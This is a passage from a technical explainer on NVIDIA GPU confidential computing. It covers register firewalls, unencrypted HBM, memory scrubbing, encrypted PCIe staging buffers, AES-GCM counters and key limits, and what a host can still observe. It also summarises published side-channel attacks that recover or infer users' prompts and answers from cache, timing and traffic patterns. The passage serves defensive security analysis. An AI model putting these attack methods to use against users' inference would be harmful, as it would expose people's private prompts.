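The hardware also restricts what data can leave the protected region. The compute engines, which run the model, can read and write only inside the region, and any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engines can access memory outside the region, but the hardware makes them encrypt any data they move out. A buggy GPU program therefore can't write a customer's prompt to memory that the host can read.

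NVIDIA adapted this design from a feature that blocks access to decrypted films while a GPU plays them. The first version for computing was Ampere Protected Memory on the A100, which Microsoft's Azure cloud offered as a limited preview in 2022. It kept only data confidential. Hopper extended confidentiality to code and added protection against tampering with both.

### The register firewall and what a scan found

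A CPU controls a GPU through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of the GPU appear as ordinary memory addresses. The first, BAR0, gives access to the GPU's control registers. On an unprotected GPU, a host administrator can use the BARs to change settings and read the user's data in GPU memory. In confidential mode, a feature called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers and leaves a few accessible for tasks such as resetting the card.

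Gu and colleagues tested this by trying to snoop on an H100 from the host. Their program read all 16 MB of the GPU's BAR0 space, four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

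The firewall clearly works, at least against reading. With protection on, the number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Gu and colleagues state in their conference slides that the decoupler hides 99.78% of control registers. That figure is less informative than it looks, because four-fifths of the addresses returned errors even with protection off, and many of them may have had no readable register to hide. A zero can also be a register's real value.

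The scan also doesn't establish that the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless. NVIDIA hasn't published what they do, and Gu and colleagues have asked it to. The fields could hold temperatures and serial numbers, but a single register that changed with the workload could reveal something about the model or its users. The researchers only read from the registers, so they didn't test whether a register that returns zero still accepts writes. Writes could let a host change settings, which might do more harm than reading them.

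The result also comes from a single H100 with fairly old firmware. The firmware version began with 96.00.61, while NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list 96.00.D9 as the minimum for that GPU. A scan of a current card could give a different count.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

The GPU's cores can multiply only unencrypted numbers, so the weights and prompts have to be unencrypted inside the cores. A GPU could still encrypt this data in its main memory, as a CPU does for a confidential VM.

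The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. NVIDIA relies on the package to keep out interposers and on the firewalls to keep out software. Leaving the data unencrypted lets the memory run at full speed. Encryption hardware would have to keep up with about 8 TB per second on a Blackwell GB300 and 22 TB per second on the newer Rubin, according to figures from VentureBeat.

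Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory depends on the card. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external video memory. The entry for the B200, the data-centre chip, doesn't mention such encryption, and the B200 very probably leaves its HBM unencrypted. This fits the way the two are built, because the RTX card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe can reach them, while the B200 uses HBM. A claim that "Blackwell encrypts its memory" may therefore be about the RTX card.

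NVIDIA's own wording adds to the confusion. The 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which sounds like HBM encryption. But Nertney's 2023 paper has nearly the same sentence about the H100, which doesn't encrypt its HBM, so the phrase is poor evidence that Blackwell does. According to a customer story on NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, model weights stay "encrypted throughout active inference". Taken literally, that is impossible, because the cores need unencrypted weights to compute.

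In its introduction to the Rubin platform, NVIDIA promises the first TEE to span a whole rack of GPUs. Such a TEE needs protected links between chips, but each GPU could still hold unencrypted data in its memory, as the H100 does. The description therefore doesn't show whether Rubin encrypts its HBM.

Leaving HBM unencrypted matters most for physical attacks. Anyone who opened the package and tapped the memory of a working GPU, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes, could read the weights directly. Encryption would add less protection against software attacks, because encryption hardware of the kind CPUs use decrypts data for every request it treats as legitimate. An attacker who got the GPU to read its own memory would receive plain data whether or not the memory was encrypted. The firewalls and the firmware that configures them would be just as important on a GPU with encrypted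 memory.

### Wiping the memory

The H100 stores data unencrypted in its HBM, so the GPU has to overwrite old data to make it unreadable. A device with encrypted memory can do this by destroying the key.

During a job, the GPU erases each sensitive block of memory when the driver frees it. Normally a copy engine erases the block, but in confidential mode the driver sends the work to SEC2, which can check signed commands. Gu and colleagues found that the driver divides a large block into chunks and signs the commands for each. SEC2 verifies the signature and fills the chunk with zeros. After the last chunk, it flushes the caches so that no copy of the data remains there. The signatures stop the host from redirecting a command to the wrong addresses and leaving the real data in place.

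When the job ends and the driver exits, the GPU locks itself until its next reset. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that the full wipe happens when the GPU next starts, so a customer's data can stay in the HBM for some time after they leave, protected by the lock. A host that delays the reset can neither read the data nor use the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur instead describe a clean-up before the VM shuts down. If Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud are right, the customer's VM may no longer exist when the wipe runs, so the customer has to trust the firmware to carry it out.

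With this lock, the GPU allows the driver to load only once per start. If the driver exited when idle, as it normally might, the card would be unusable until a reset. NVIDIA's "persistence mode" prevents this by keeping the driver loaded between programs.

### Counters, timers and developer-tools mode

Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, which record events inside the GPU, such as how often it accesses memory. Programmers use them to find out why code is slow. The host could use them to spy without breaking into the VM, because the server's remote-management processor can normally read them.

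The reason for the limit on timers is less clear. NVIDIA's release notes list cudaEventElapsedTime, the standard function for timing GPU work, as unsupported in confidential mode. Timing can leak information, as Telekine's attack on an image classifier showed, but NVIDIA gives no security reason in the notes and says a later release might restore the function, which suggests an engineering limitation.

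Programs in the VM can still measure time in other ways. FlashInfer, a library that speeds up language models, times several versions of a GPU program and keeps the fastest. In confidential mode, it reads the GPU's global timer register instead, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Losing the function is therefore mainly an inconvenience to programmers, and doesn't stop the host from timing activity on the bus with its own clock.

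Developer-tools mode turns the counters back on so that programmers can profile their code. NVIDIA's descriptions of what else it changes conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the encryption and staging buffers keep working, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that the protections are off, although the driver follows the same steps as in confidential mode. It is safer to assume that this mode protects nothing and to use it only with test data.

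A dishonest host could start a customer's GPU in developer-tools mode, and programs would run much as they do in confidential mode. The customer couldn't detect this from the "ready" flag, because developer-tools mode sets it automatically. NVIDIA says that the GPU's signed report identifies the mode and that attestation then fails, but this protects only customers who check the report before sending their data.

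## How weights, prompts and commands travel over PCIe

The firewall that blocks the host from the GPU's memory also blocks the customer's confidential VM, because the VM's reads and writes would arrive over the same PCIe bus. The CPU also blocks the GPU from the VM's private memory, so the VM and GPU exchange everything through the staging buffer. The sender encrypts or signs the data before placing it there, and the receiver checks it before using it. Hardware encryption of the PCIe link would make the buffer unnecessary, but according to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the buffer as of driver version 590.

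NVIDIA had to apply this rule to a lot of older software that was written on the assumption that the bus was safe. Gu and colleagues instrumented the drivers of an H100 and found six routes across PCIe, with different formats and keys.

| Data path | What travels on it | GPU engine | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls (RPCs) | Management commands, replies and event notices | GSP | Encrypted contents, readable headers |
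| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small reads and writes by the kernel-mode driver | GSP | Encrypted |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | GSP | Encrypted |
| Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) | Pages that the driver moves between CPU and GPU memory, and the commands to move them | SEC2 and copy engines | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands and data |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | SEC2 | Signed but not encrypted |
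| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers, GPU programs and the commands to run them | SEC2 and copy engines | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA, with the details inferred |

The three GSP routes carry the driver's management traffic. For example, to write to protected GPU memory, the kernel-mode driver encrypts the data into a staging buffer and sends an RPC with the size and the two addresses. The GSP then fetches and decrypts the data. Gu and colleagues counted 4,394 such reads and writes over the life of one VM. The logged sizes ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes, so the total was at most 18 MB, far less than the size of a large model.

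The customer's weights, prompts and answers normally travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on GPUs. The part of the CUDA driver that runs inside an application is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see which keys this driver fetches and when it calls an encryption library, but they call the rest of their account speculation. The UVM driver does a similar job and is open-source, so it is the best guide to the steps they could not see.

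### What AES-GCM computes for each message

AES-GCM takes the key K, the IV, the plain data P and, optionally, some associated data A, which stay readable but which nobody can change unnoticed. It returns the ciphertext C and the tag T:

(C, T) = Enc_K(IV, A, P)

The sender makes C with the exclusive-or formula given earlier, starting the block count at 2. The tag takes three more steps:

H = AES_K(0)

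S = X_1·H^m ⊕ X_2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H

T = S ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ 1)

H is a secret number that depends only on the key. X_1 to X_m are the 128-bit blocks of A and C, followed by a block that records their lengths. The multiplication takes place in a finite field with 2^128 elements, so every product is also 128 bits long. S is a fingerprint of the message that nobody can compute without H, and the last line masks it with a value that changes with every IV.

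Memory-fault reports, for example, use associated data. Each report has a bit that marks it as valid, which the driver can read without decrypting anything. In *uvm_conf_computing.h*, part of the source code for NVIDIA's UVM driver, the function that decrypts faults the GPU can retry takes this bit as an input, so the tag check fails if the host flips it.

### A block of weights going in

Suppose the VM has read a file of weights, decrypted it with the disk key and now holds the weights in its private memory. *机密计算* (2024), a blog post whose title means "confidential computing", quotes and annotates the UVM driver's code for moving such data to the GPU. The driver works through the data one memory page at a time, usually 4 KB:

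1. The driver takes a free staging buffer from a pool. A second shared area next to it has room for one tag per page.
2. The CPU encrypts the page with the copy engine's CPU-to-GPU key and the next IV in the sequence. It writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer and the tag to the second area.
3. The driver gives the copy engine a decrypt command with the addresses of the ciphertext, the tag and the destination.
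4. The copy engine reads the ciphertext and the tag over PCIe, decrypts the page into the protected region, and compares the tag with one it computes itself.

A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 GB, or about 34 million pages, each with its own IV and tag.

Most programs copy their weights with CUDA's copy functions, and the closed-source driver encrypts them. Gu and colleagues substituted their own version of OpenSSL, the encryption library that this driver calls, and matched the keys passing through it to keys from the SPDM session. CUDA uses the copy engines' user-mode keys to copy data, while the UVM driver uses the kernel-mode keys. We can infer fairly safely that CUDA then leaves the ciphertext in a staging buffer for a copy engine to fetch, because Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same route in general terms. It is less certain that CUDA also encrypts page by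 page. It may well use larger messages, which would use up fewer IVs.

Some CUDA programs speed up copying by registering some of their own memory so that the GPU can read it directly. This can't work when the CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's memory, and NVIDIA lists the registration functions as incompatible with confidential mode.

### A prompt's tokens

The prompt reaches the VM over TLS. The inference software decrypts it and converts the text to tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. At four bytes each, 1,000 tokens take up 4,000 bytes, or about one memory page.

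The prompt then takes the same path as the weights. The CUDA driver encrypts the tokens with a copy engine's CPU-to-GPU user key and presumably, as with the weights, puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the tokens into the protected region. If the prompt and the weights go through the same copy engine, they share a key, and only the IVs keep their ciphertexts independent. AES-GCM adds no padding, so the ciphertext is as long as the data, and the host can see that length.

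### A command to run a GPU program

Once the weights and prompt are in place, the VM has to tell the GPU to start computing. On an unprotected GPU, the driver writes commands into a buffer in main memory and adds the buffer's address to a queue. It then advances the queue's end pointer and signals the GPU, which fetches and runs the commands. A host that could alter the queue could make the GPU rerun old commands or skip some.

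The queue and its pointer can be kept in the protected region, but the VM can't write there, so an engine inside the GPU has to write them for it. The VM also needs a way to send that engine commands from outside the region. NVIDIA uses SEC2, an engine that accepts commands from unprotected memory if they come with a valid HMAC.

When the UVM driver starts, it writes a few set-up commands to shared memory and signs them with SEC2's kernel-mode HMAC key. It leaves them unencrypted because they are standard commands that contain no secrets. According to comments in NVIDIA's source file, SEC2 can check a signed list of up to 512 bytes, and the UVM driver never needs more than 80 bytes. After checking the signature, SEC2 sets up 16 work-launch channels, whose queues are in the protected region. Each channel is served by a copy engine and has a partner channel that resets it after every task.

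A work-launch channel alternates between two lists of commands. The "decrypt" list never changes, while the driver supplies a new "run" list for each task. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the cycle from the driver's code:

1. The driver writes the commands for a task, such as updating the GPU's page tables. It encrypts them with the CPU-to-GPU kernel key of the channel's copy engine and puts them in the staging buffer.
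2. The driver fills in a run list with the addresses for this task, encrypts it and puts it in the staging buffer too.
3. The decrypt list, already inside the GPU, makes the copy engine fetch the run list, check its tag and decrypt it into the protected region.
4. The run list makes the copy engine fetch and decrypt the task's commands, add them to the queue of another copy engine, and start that engine.
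5. The other copy engine carries out the task, using its own keys for any data it moves.
6. The run list signals the partner channel, which moves the work-launch channel's pointer forward by two entries, so that the next cycle begins with the decrypt list.

The channels report their progress through semaphores, small counters that the GPU encrypts and writes to the staging buffer for the driver to decrypt. After set-up, if the host alters a command in the staging buffer, the tag check inside the GPU fails. SEC2's own queue and semaphores stay unprotected in shared memory, so the host can still interfere to some extent.

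This cycle serves memory management, such as moving pages. The CUDA driver starts GPU programs, and less is known about how it does this. To run a program, the GPU needs its code, its arguments and a launch description, which contains the number of threads to run and the location of the code. NVIDIA says that the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers and GPU programs before they cross PCIe. The slides of Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, name a "Secure Work Launch" path for these buffers and programs.

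Gu and colleagues found that the CUDA driver fetches the copy engines' keys and SEC2's two user-mode keys, one for encryption and one for HMACs. They infer that the copy engines bring in the code, since it is large, and that SEC2 may fetch and decrypt the arguments and the launch description. The commands may go through SEC2 or through channels like the UVM driver's. This account is plausible, but a key's existence is weak evidence of how a driver uses it, since Gu and colleagues also found that the kernel-mode driver derives a SEC2 encryption key for memory scrubbing and never uses it.

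Protected channels are also limited in number. In the release notes for the H100's general release, NVIDIA (2024) allowed at most 18 CUDA contexts at a time. A context is roughly one program's session with the GPU. NVIDIA attributes the cap to a system-wide limit on secure copy-engine channels.

### An output token coming back

The GPU program leaves the chosen token in the protected region. SEC2 can't encrypt, so a copy engine has to send the token out. The UVM driver's code again shows the likely steps:

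1. The driver records the IV that the copy engine is about to use.
2. The copy engine encrypts the data with its GPU-to-CPU key and writes the ciphertext and tag to shared memory.
3. The CPU checks the tag with the recorded IV and decrypts the data into the VM's private memory. If the check fails, the decryption function returns an error.

According to the slides, transfers from the GPU generally follow the same outline, with the driver decrypting the data inside the VM. CUDA would use the copy engine's user-mode key for this transfer. The inference software then converts the token to text and sends it to the user over TLS. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a long answer can require hundreds of these small transfers.

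The table lists who does what for each of the four items. In every case the ciphertext waits in the staging buffer.

| Item | Who encrypts it | Key | Who checks the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | CUDA driver in the VM | Copy engine's user key, CPU to GPU | Copy engine |
| Prompt tokens | CUDA driver in the VM | Copy engine's user key, CPU to GPU | Copy engine |
| Command to run a GPU program | CUDA driver in the VM | SEC2's or a copy engine's user key (inferred) | SEC2 or a copy engine (inferred) |
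| Output token | Copy engine | Copy engine's user key, GPU to CPU | CUDA driver in the VM |

### How counters defeat replay

Replay fails because both ends derive the IV from their own message counters. Each channel has one counter for each direction.

Suppose the counters for a channel stand at 7 on both sides. The VM encrypts prompt A with IV 7, the GPU accepts it, and both counters move to 8. The host has kept a copy of the ciphertext and its tag. The VM now encrypts prompt B with IV 8, but the host overwrites it with the old copy before the GPU reads it. Here is the GPU's calculation both times, with 4-bit numbers in place of the real 128-bit ones:

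| | Prompt A arrives the first time | Host resends prompt A |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's counter | 7 | 8 |
| Fingerprint S of the ciphertext | 1010 | 1010 |
| Mask AES_K(IV ‖ 1) | 0110 | 0011 |
| Tag the GPU computes (S ⊕ mask) | 1100 | 1001 |
| Tag in the staging buffer | 1100 | 1100 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

With a full 128-bit tag, this replay always fails. AES with a fixed key never turns two different inputs into the same output, so the masks for 7 and 8 differ, while S stays the same.

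The same check detects missing and reordered messages. If the host delivers message 9 in place of message 8, the GPU uses IV 8 and the tag doesn't match.

The UVM driver also applies this principle to data from the GPU. It gives the copy engine a scratch address where the engine can write the IV it used, but the driver decrypts with the IV from its own record. Because the driver keeps a separate IV for each page, it can decrypt pages in any order without losing the protection.

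All this depends on the sender never using an IV twice with the same key. Besides exposing P ⊕ P′, a repeated IV endangers the tags. The two masks are then equal and cancel out:

T ⊕ T′ = S ⊕ S′

An eavesdropper knows both tags and both ciphertexts, so H is the only unknown in this equation. Solving it gives a list of candidates for H. With the right one, the attacker can alter later messages under the same key and correct their tags to match.

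NVIDIA's driver guards against accidental IV reuse. When software reserves an IV in advance, the driver marks it as fresh. Encrypting with the IV removes the mark, and trying to encrypt with it again returns an error. *机密计算* shows that the driver also takes a lock before each encryption, because two threads using a channel at once might otherwise get the same IV.

### How much traffic one key can carry

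NIST SP 800-38D, Dworkin's standard for AES-GCM, limits how long a message can be and how many messages may share a key. The 32-bit block count restricts a single message to just under 64 GiB. The UVM driver's encryption function accepts at most 4 GiB, well within that limit.

The limit on the number of messages depends on how the sender chooses its IVs. A sender that picks them at random must stop after 2^32 messages, because two random IVs might be the same. NVIDIA generates its IVs deterministically from a counter, and the standard lets such a sender continue until the counter runs out of values.

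Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2^96 − 1, after which the software must replace the key. That is the number of possible 96-bit IVs, but channels that share a key have to divide them up, so no single channel can reach that limit. Two comments in the driver's code give a more useful figure of 64 bits. According to one, quoted in *机密计算*, encryption fails when a 64-bit counter overflows. The other gives the same width for memory-fault reports.

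NVIDIA measured encrypted traffic between the CPU and the H100 at roughly 4 GB per second. If every message is a 4 KB page and a single channel carries them all, then:

messages per second = 4,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 977,000

time to overflow = 2^64 / 977,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^13 seconds ≈ 600,000 years

Yet NVIDIA's 2024 release notes list IV exhaustion as a known issue that crashes the application, and the August 2025 notes repeat the warning for one mode. Some counters may be much shorter than 64 bits, though the warning could also be a formality. The driver's code gives some support to the idea of shorter counters. One function reports how many messages a channel can still encrypt, and another "rotates" the IV at both ends, regardless of the message count. NVIDIA would have little need for these functions if the counter lasted 600,000 years. With the same traffic, a 32-bit message count would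 run out in 73 minutes, after 17.6 TB. The release notes don't state the width, and later drivers may differ from the early one in the blog post, so a customer with heavy, continuous traffic can't rely on the 600,000-year figure.

When the counter runs out, transfers fail. This is much safer than starting again from zero, which would repeat every IV.

A key also wears out gradually, even if no IV ever repeats. AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, but truly random blocks would sometimes coincide. The longer an eavesdropper watches, the more informative the absence of coincidences becomes. After σ blocks, the eavesdropper's advantage, meaning how much better than chance they can distinguish the encryption from random noise, is at most about

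σ² / 2^129

To keep this below one in 2^32, or about one in four billion, a key may encrypt 2^48.5 blocks, or 6,400 TB, which takes 18 days at 4 GB per second. A stricter limit of one in 2^50 allows 12.4 TB, which takes 52 minutes at the same speed. Exceeding either limit weakens the mathematical guarantee but doesn't reveal the key or the model. Customers can choose how strict to be, since NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the documentation for its GPU management library, include a threshold for replacing keys. The threshold is expressed as attacker advantage and has a minimum and a maximum.

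### Why the virtual machine has to restart

In the first general release, the driver couldn't replace a key while the VM was running. NVIDIA therefore promised confidentiality only "up to the limits" of the NIST standard and told users to restart the VM once they reached those limits. A restart brings a new SPDM handshake, a new master secret and 44 new keys, so the counters can safely start again. Messages recorded before the restart can't be replayed successfully, because they fail the tag check under the new keys.

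NVIDIA later added key rotation, which replaces keys without a restart, but not for every configuration. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, Blackwell GPUs don't support it, and neither does Protected PCIe, the mode in which one VM uses eight Hopper GPUs. For Protected PCIe, the advice is still to shut down the VM and launch it again. That leaves a VM with a single Hopper GPU as the supported case. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in a white paper from the same month that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but they don't mention these exceptions.

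How often this matters depends on the workload. A chatbot server loads its weights once and then exchanges a few kilobytes per request. At 1,000 requests per second and 4 KB each, it would take about 50 years to reach the looser limit of 6.4 million GB. A server that constantly moves data between CPU and GPU memory because its models don't fit on the GPU could reach it in weeks. Each time such a server restarts, it must also check the GPU's signed report again and resend all the weights through the staging buffer.

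## What the host can still observe or alter on the channel

AES-GCM stops the host from reading data in the staging buffer or changing it unnoticed. The host can still see when data moves, how much is transferred, and whatever the driver leaves unencrypted beside it. Gu and colleagues examined the six data paths to find out how much information this exposes. They assigned one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server, ran driver versions 550 and 570, and logged what the drivers placed in shared memory. For remote procedure calls, they also read that memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

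Gu and colleagues didn't recover any weights, prompts or answers. The exposed items were mostly queue pointers, message headers and completion signals. They conclude in their conference slides that the design protects bulk data but not always the context around it.

| Data path | Contents | Activity the host can infer | Operations the host might disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | Encrypted | Number, timing and sometimes type of calls (headers read from the hypervisor) | Order, repetition or omission of calls |
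| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | Whether a transfer is large or small (timing difference measured inside the VM) | None reported |
| Memory faults | Encrypted | When a fault occurs (found by tracing the drivers) | None reported |
| Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) | Data encrypted, set-up commands readable | State of SEC2's command queue (found by tracing the drivers) | Which set-up commands SEC2 fetches |
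| Memory scrubbing | Commands readable | When the VM erases memory (found by tracing the drivers) | Signals that erasing has finished |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues judged the disturbances in the last column possible, but they report no experiment in which they carried one out.

### Readable headers on management calls

The kernel-mode driver sends management commands to the GSP through one queue in shared memory and receives replies through another. Gu and colleagues logged this traffic and labelled it with the names of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit.

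The hypervisor could see only ciphertext in the body of each message, but it could read the header and the pointers that show which message each side will handle next. A host that watches the pointers can count the calls and see when the GPU replies. The header also gives the number of queue slots a message fills. According to Gu and colleagues, a host can identify the command type of a message longer than one slot with high accuracy, though they give no figure. These calls manage the GPU's resources, so their pattern might show when a program starts, but it wouldn't show what a user typed.

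The host can also overwrite the pointers. Gu and colleagues argue that this could make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder calls, which would partly undermine the integrity of the computation. It's unclear how much such an attack could achieve. If this path takes its IVs from a message counter, as the copy engines do, a repeated or out-of-order call should fail its tag check. The attack would then only stall the GPU, which the host can already do by cutting the power.

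### Timing of transfers and faults

Gu and colleagues also timed the 4,394 GSP transfers they counted (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the call that requests a transfer accounts for most of the delay. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but could not easily tell small ones apart.

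The researchers measured these times with a modified driver inside the VM. A host would have to estimate them from when requests and replies appear in the queues, and the paper doesn't report an attempt to do so. The timing may also add little to what the host already learns from seeing the length of each ciphertext.

To study memory faults, Gu and colleagues wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused them. The GSP encrypted the fault reports, but the pointer to the newest report was in a register that the host can read. They consider the risk low because faults are rare, which is reasonable for a model that fits in GPU memory. But a program faults far more often if it relies on UVM to fetch pages on demand, and the pointer would then give the host a rough record of the program's paging.

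### Unprotected queues and completion signals

The host might use SEC2's unprotected command queue to point SEC2 to a different list of commands. The signature check should stop a forged list. It is less clear whether it would stop an old list with a valid signature, and Gu and colleagues report no test of this. The risk is mostly limited to set-up, because the work-launch channels protect their own queues and completion signals.

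Memory scrubbing has a similar weakness. The erase commands are readable, so the host can see when the VM frees memory. SEC2 can't encrypt, so the host could also forge SEC2's signal that erasing has finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data. The harm is probably limited, because the memory remains in the protected region and belongs to the same VM until the GPU resets. Another program inside that VM would be the most likely to see the old data.

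The CUDA path matters most to customers because their weights, prompts and answers travel over it. Gu and colleagues ran a small CUDA program that allocated memory, copied data and launched a GPU program, but because the driver's code is closed, they could not tell how it protects its queues and completion signals. They rated both confidentiality and integrity on this path as unknown, so the lack of a reported flaw there is weak evidence that none exists.

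### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue metadata as well as the message bodies, for both remote procedure calls and SEC2. For transfers through the GSP, they suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays. Random delays are weaker because an observer can average them out over many transfers, but equal times would make every small transfer as slow as a large one.

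SEC2's completion signals are harder to fix because NVIDIA would have to change SEC2 itself or route the signals through an engine that can encrypt, as the work-launch channels already do with the copy engines.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but there is no sign of a public reply. As of August 2026, NVIDIA's list of people credited with reporting vulnerabilities included none of the researchers. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes don't mention the exposed metadata or signals among the known issues, but those notes predate the paper's publication.

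A later driver change affects one path that Gu and colleagues studied. Earlier drivers signed erase commands with the same key as UVM's set-up commands, while newer ones use a separate key, which limits the damage if an attacker steals one of the keys. The host can still read the erase commands, and the completion signals are still unprotected. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use the spare scrubbing key to encrypt the commands.

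NVIDIA may not regard everything the host can observe or alter as a flaw. Nertney's discussion of side channels in the 2023 white paper on the H100 covers the monitoring and debugging features that confidential mode restricts, but not the size or timing of encrypted traffic.

### Why encryption leaves length and timing visible

Encryption hides the data crossing the bus, but the host can still see the size and timing of each transfer. AES-GCM adds no padding, so at four bytes per token, the host can tell a prompt of 100 tokens (400 bytes) from one of 1,000 (4,000 bytes). If the GPU returns an answer one token at a time, the host can estimate the answer's length by counting transfers and the model's speed by measuring the gaps between them.

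This is clearest when a server handles one request at a time. Busy servers batch many requests, so a single transfer may contain tokens for dozens of users. The host would see the total but couldn't easily separate one user's share.

Padding can hide a prompt's length with little delay. If the VM padded every short prompt to 4,096 bytes, all prompts of up to 1,024 tokens would appear the same size, and each would take about a microsecond to send at 4 GB per second. *OTRO* (2026), a design for protecting the software that splits prompts into tokens, uses a related method called length bucketing, which sorts requests into a few size classes so that an observer learns only the class.

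Hiding timing adds more overhead. To conceal when an answer ends, the server would have to either keep sending dummy tokens up to a fixed maximum, which would waste capacity on short answers, or hold back every answer until a fixed time, which would make users with short answers wait longer than necessary.

### Prompts recovered from a confidential VM

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most serious published attack on prompts in a confidential VM. The attack targets the tokenizer, which normally runs on the CPU, and doesn't involve the GPU channel. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, and the entries it reads depend on the text. Intel TDX encrypts the VM's memory, but the host still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the VM. The researchers used this to work out which parts of the table the tokenizer had read.

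From a single recording, the attack reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The tests used three generations of Intel server processors and VMs with one virtual CPU. Prompts might be harder to recover from a large server that tokenizes many at once.

Confidential mode on the GPU can't prevent this leak, because the host learns the prompt before the VM sends it to the GPU. Intel excludes such side channels from its threat model. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several companies that offer private AI services, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their techniques depend on Intel features, so they don't apply directly to AMD's confidential VMs, though other researchers have shown cache attacks on those.

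Software can close this leak by making the tokenizer's memory accesses look the same for every text. Hornetz and colleagues built such a tokenizer for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They call the slowdown acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time. *OTRO* has the same aim and uses oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which memory locations a program needs. Its threat model assumes that all traffic between CPU and GPU is encrypted, but an ordinary tokenizer still leaks under that assumption. Oblivious RAM doesn't hide the prompt's length, so the design also needs length bucketing.

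Much less is known about the later stages of inference. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, found no systematic studies of leaks in TEEs from attention patterns, the KV cache (stored results for earlier tokens), or speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them.

### Ordinary GPUs and network traffic

Studies on unprotected hardware show how much timing can reveal when conditions suit the attacker. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines a server whose tenants each have their own GPU. One tenant, with no special privileges, attacks by repeatedly timing how long their GPU takes to read their own data from main memory. These reads slow down when a language model on a neighbouring GPU writes heavily to memory behind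 the same controller.

The length of each slow period tracked the length of the model's answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The same measurement could also reveal whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, but only for models that refuse briefly, such as Qwen2.5, and not for Mistral-7B.

The attack also requires the victim to send more than about 2 GB per second to main memory for a sustained period, as some models do when they don't fit on the GPU. Even then, the attacker failed to separate individual requests in about a third of new runs. A production serving system that moved data in short bursts leaked nothing measurable. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers nearly removed the signal. Making the victim touch a constant 256 MiB of memory reduced the attacker to guessing, but it slowed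 the victim by an amount that Song and colleagues have not fully measured.

Song and colleagues don't report any tests in confidential mode. Encryption by itself wouldn't stop this kind of interference, since the staging buffer is in main memory too. But the signal grows with the number of different memory pages the victim touches, so it might be weak if the driver keeps reusing a small pool of staging buffers.

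*PAGE404* (2026) describes a related attack on GPU isolation that estimates the lengths of prompts and answers by timing the movement of memory pages. The evidence comes from 20 prompts to a small Gemma model that processed one request at a time. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) recovered the actual tokens a model generated. Their program ran on the same machine as the model and used the shared CPU cache to detect which entries the model read from its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. If the GPU does these lookups inside the protected region, the CPU cache doesn't record them.

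The host can also watch the confidential VM's TLS-encrypted network traffic. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a prompt, even when the service groups several tokens into one packet. *NetEcho* (2025) uses packet lengths to estimate token lengths, which helps an attacker guess the text of the answer. This works because network packets contain text, and words differ in length. On PCIe, each token is a number of fixed size, so the traffic can reveal how many tokens pass and when, but not how long the words are. A service that pads its PCIe traffic but streams its answers word by word over the network still exposes packet sizes and timing to the host.

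## Direct encrypted device access with PCIe IDE and TDISP

The host can watch the CPU-to-GPU channel partly because the staging buffer and its queues are in shared memory. The buffer also slows transfers, since software on the CPU has to encrypt everything the VM sends. The PCIe standard now lets the GPU read and write the confidential VM's private memory directly, with hardware at each end of the link encrypting the traffic.

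Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the packets on the PCIe link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a VM checks a device and gives it access to the VM's private memory. Intel's CPU-side implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O).

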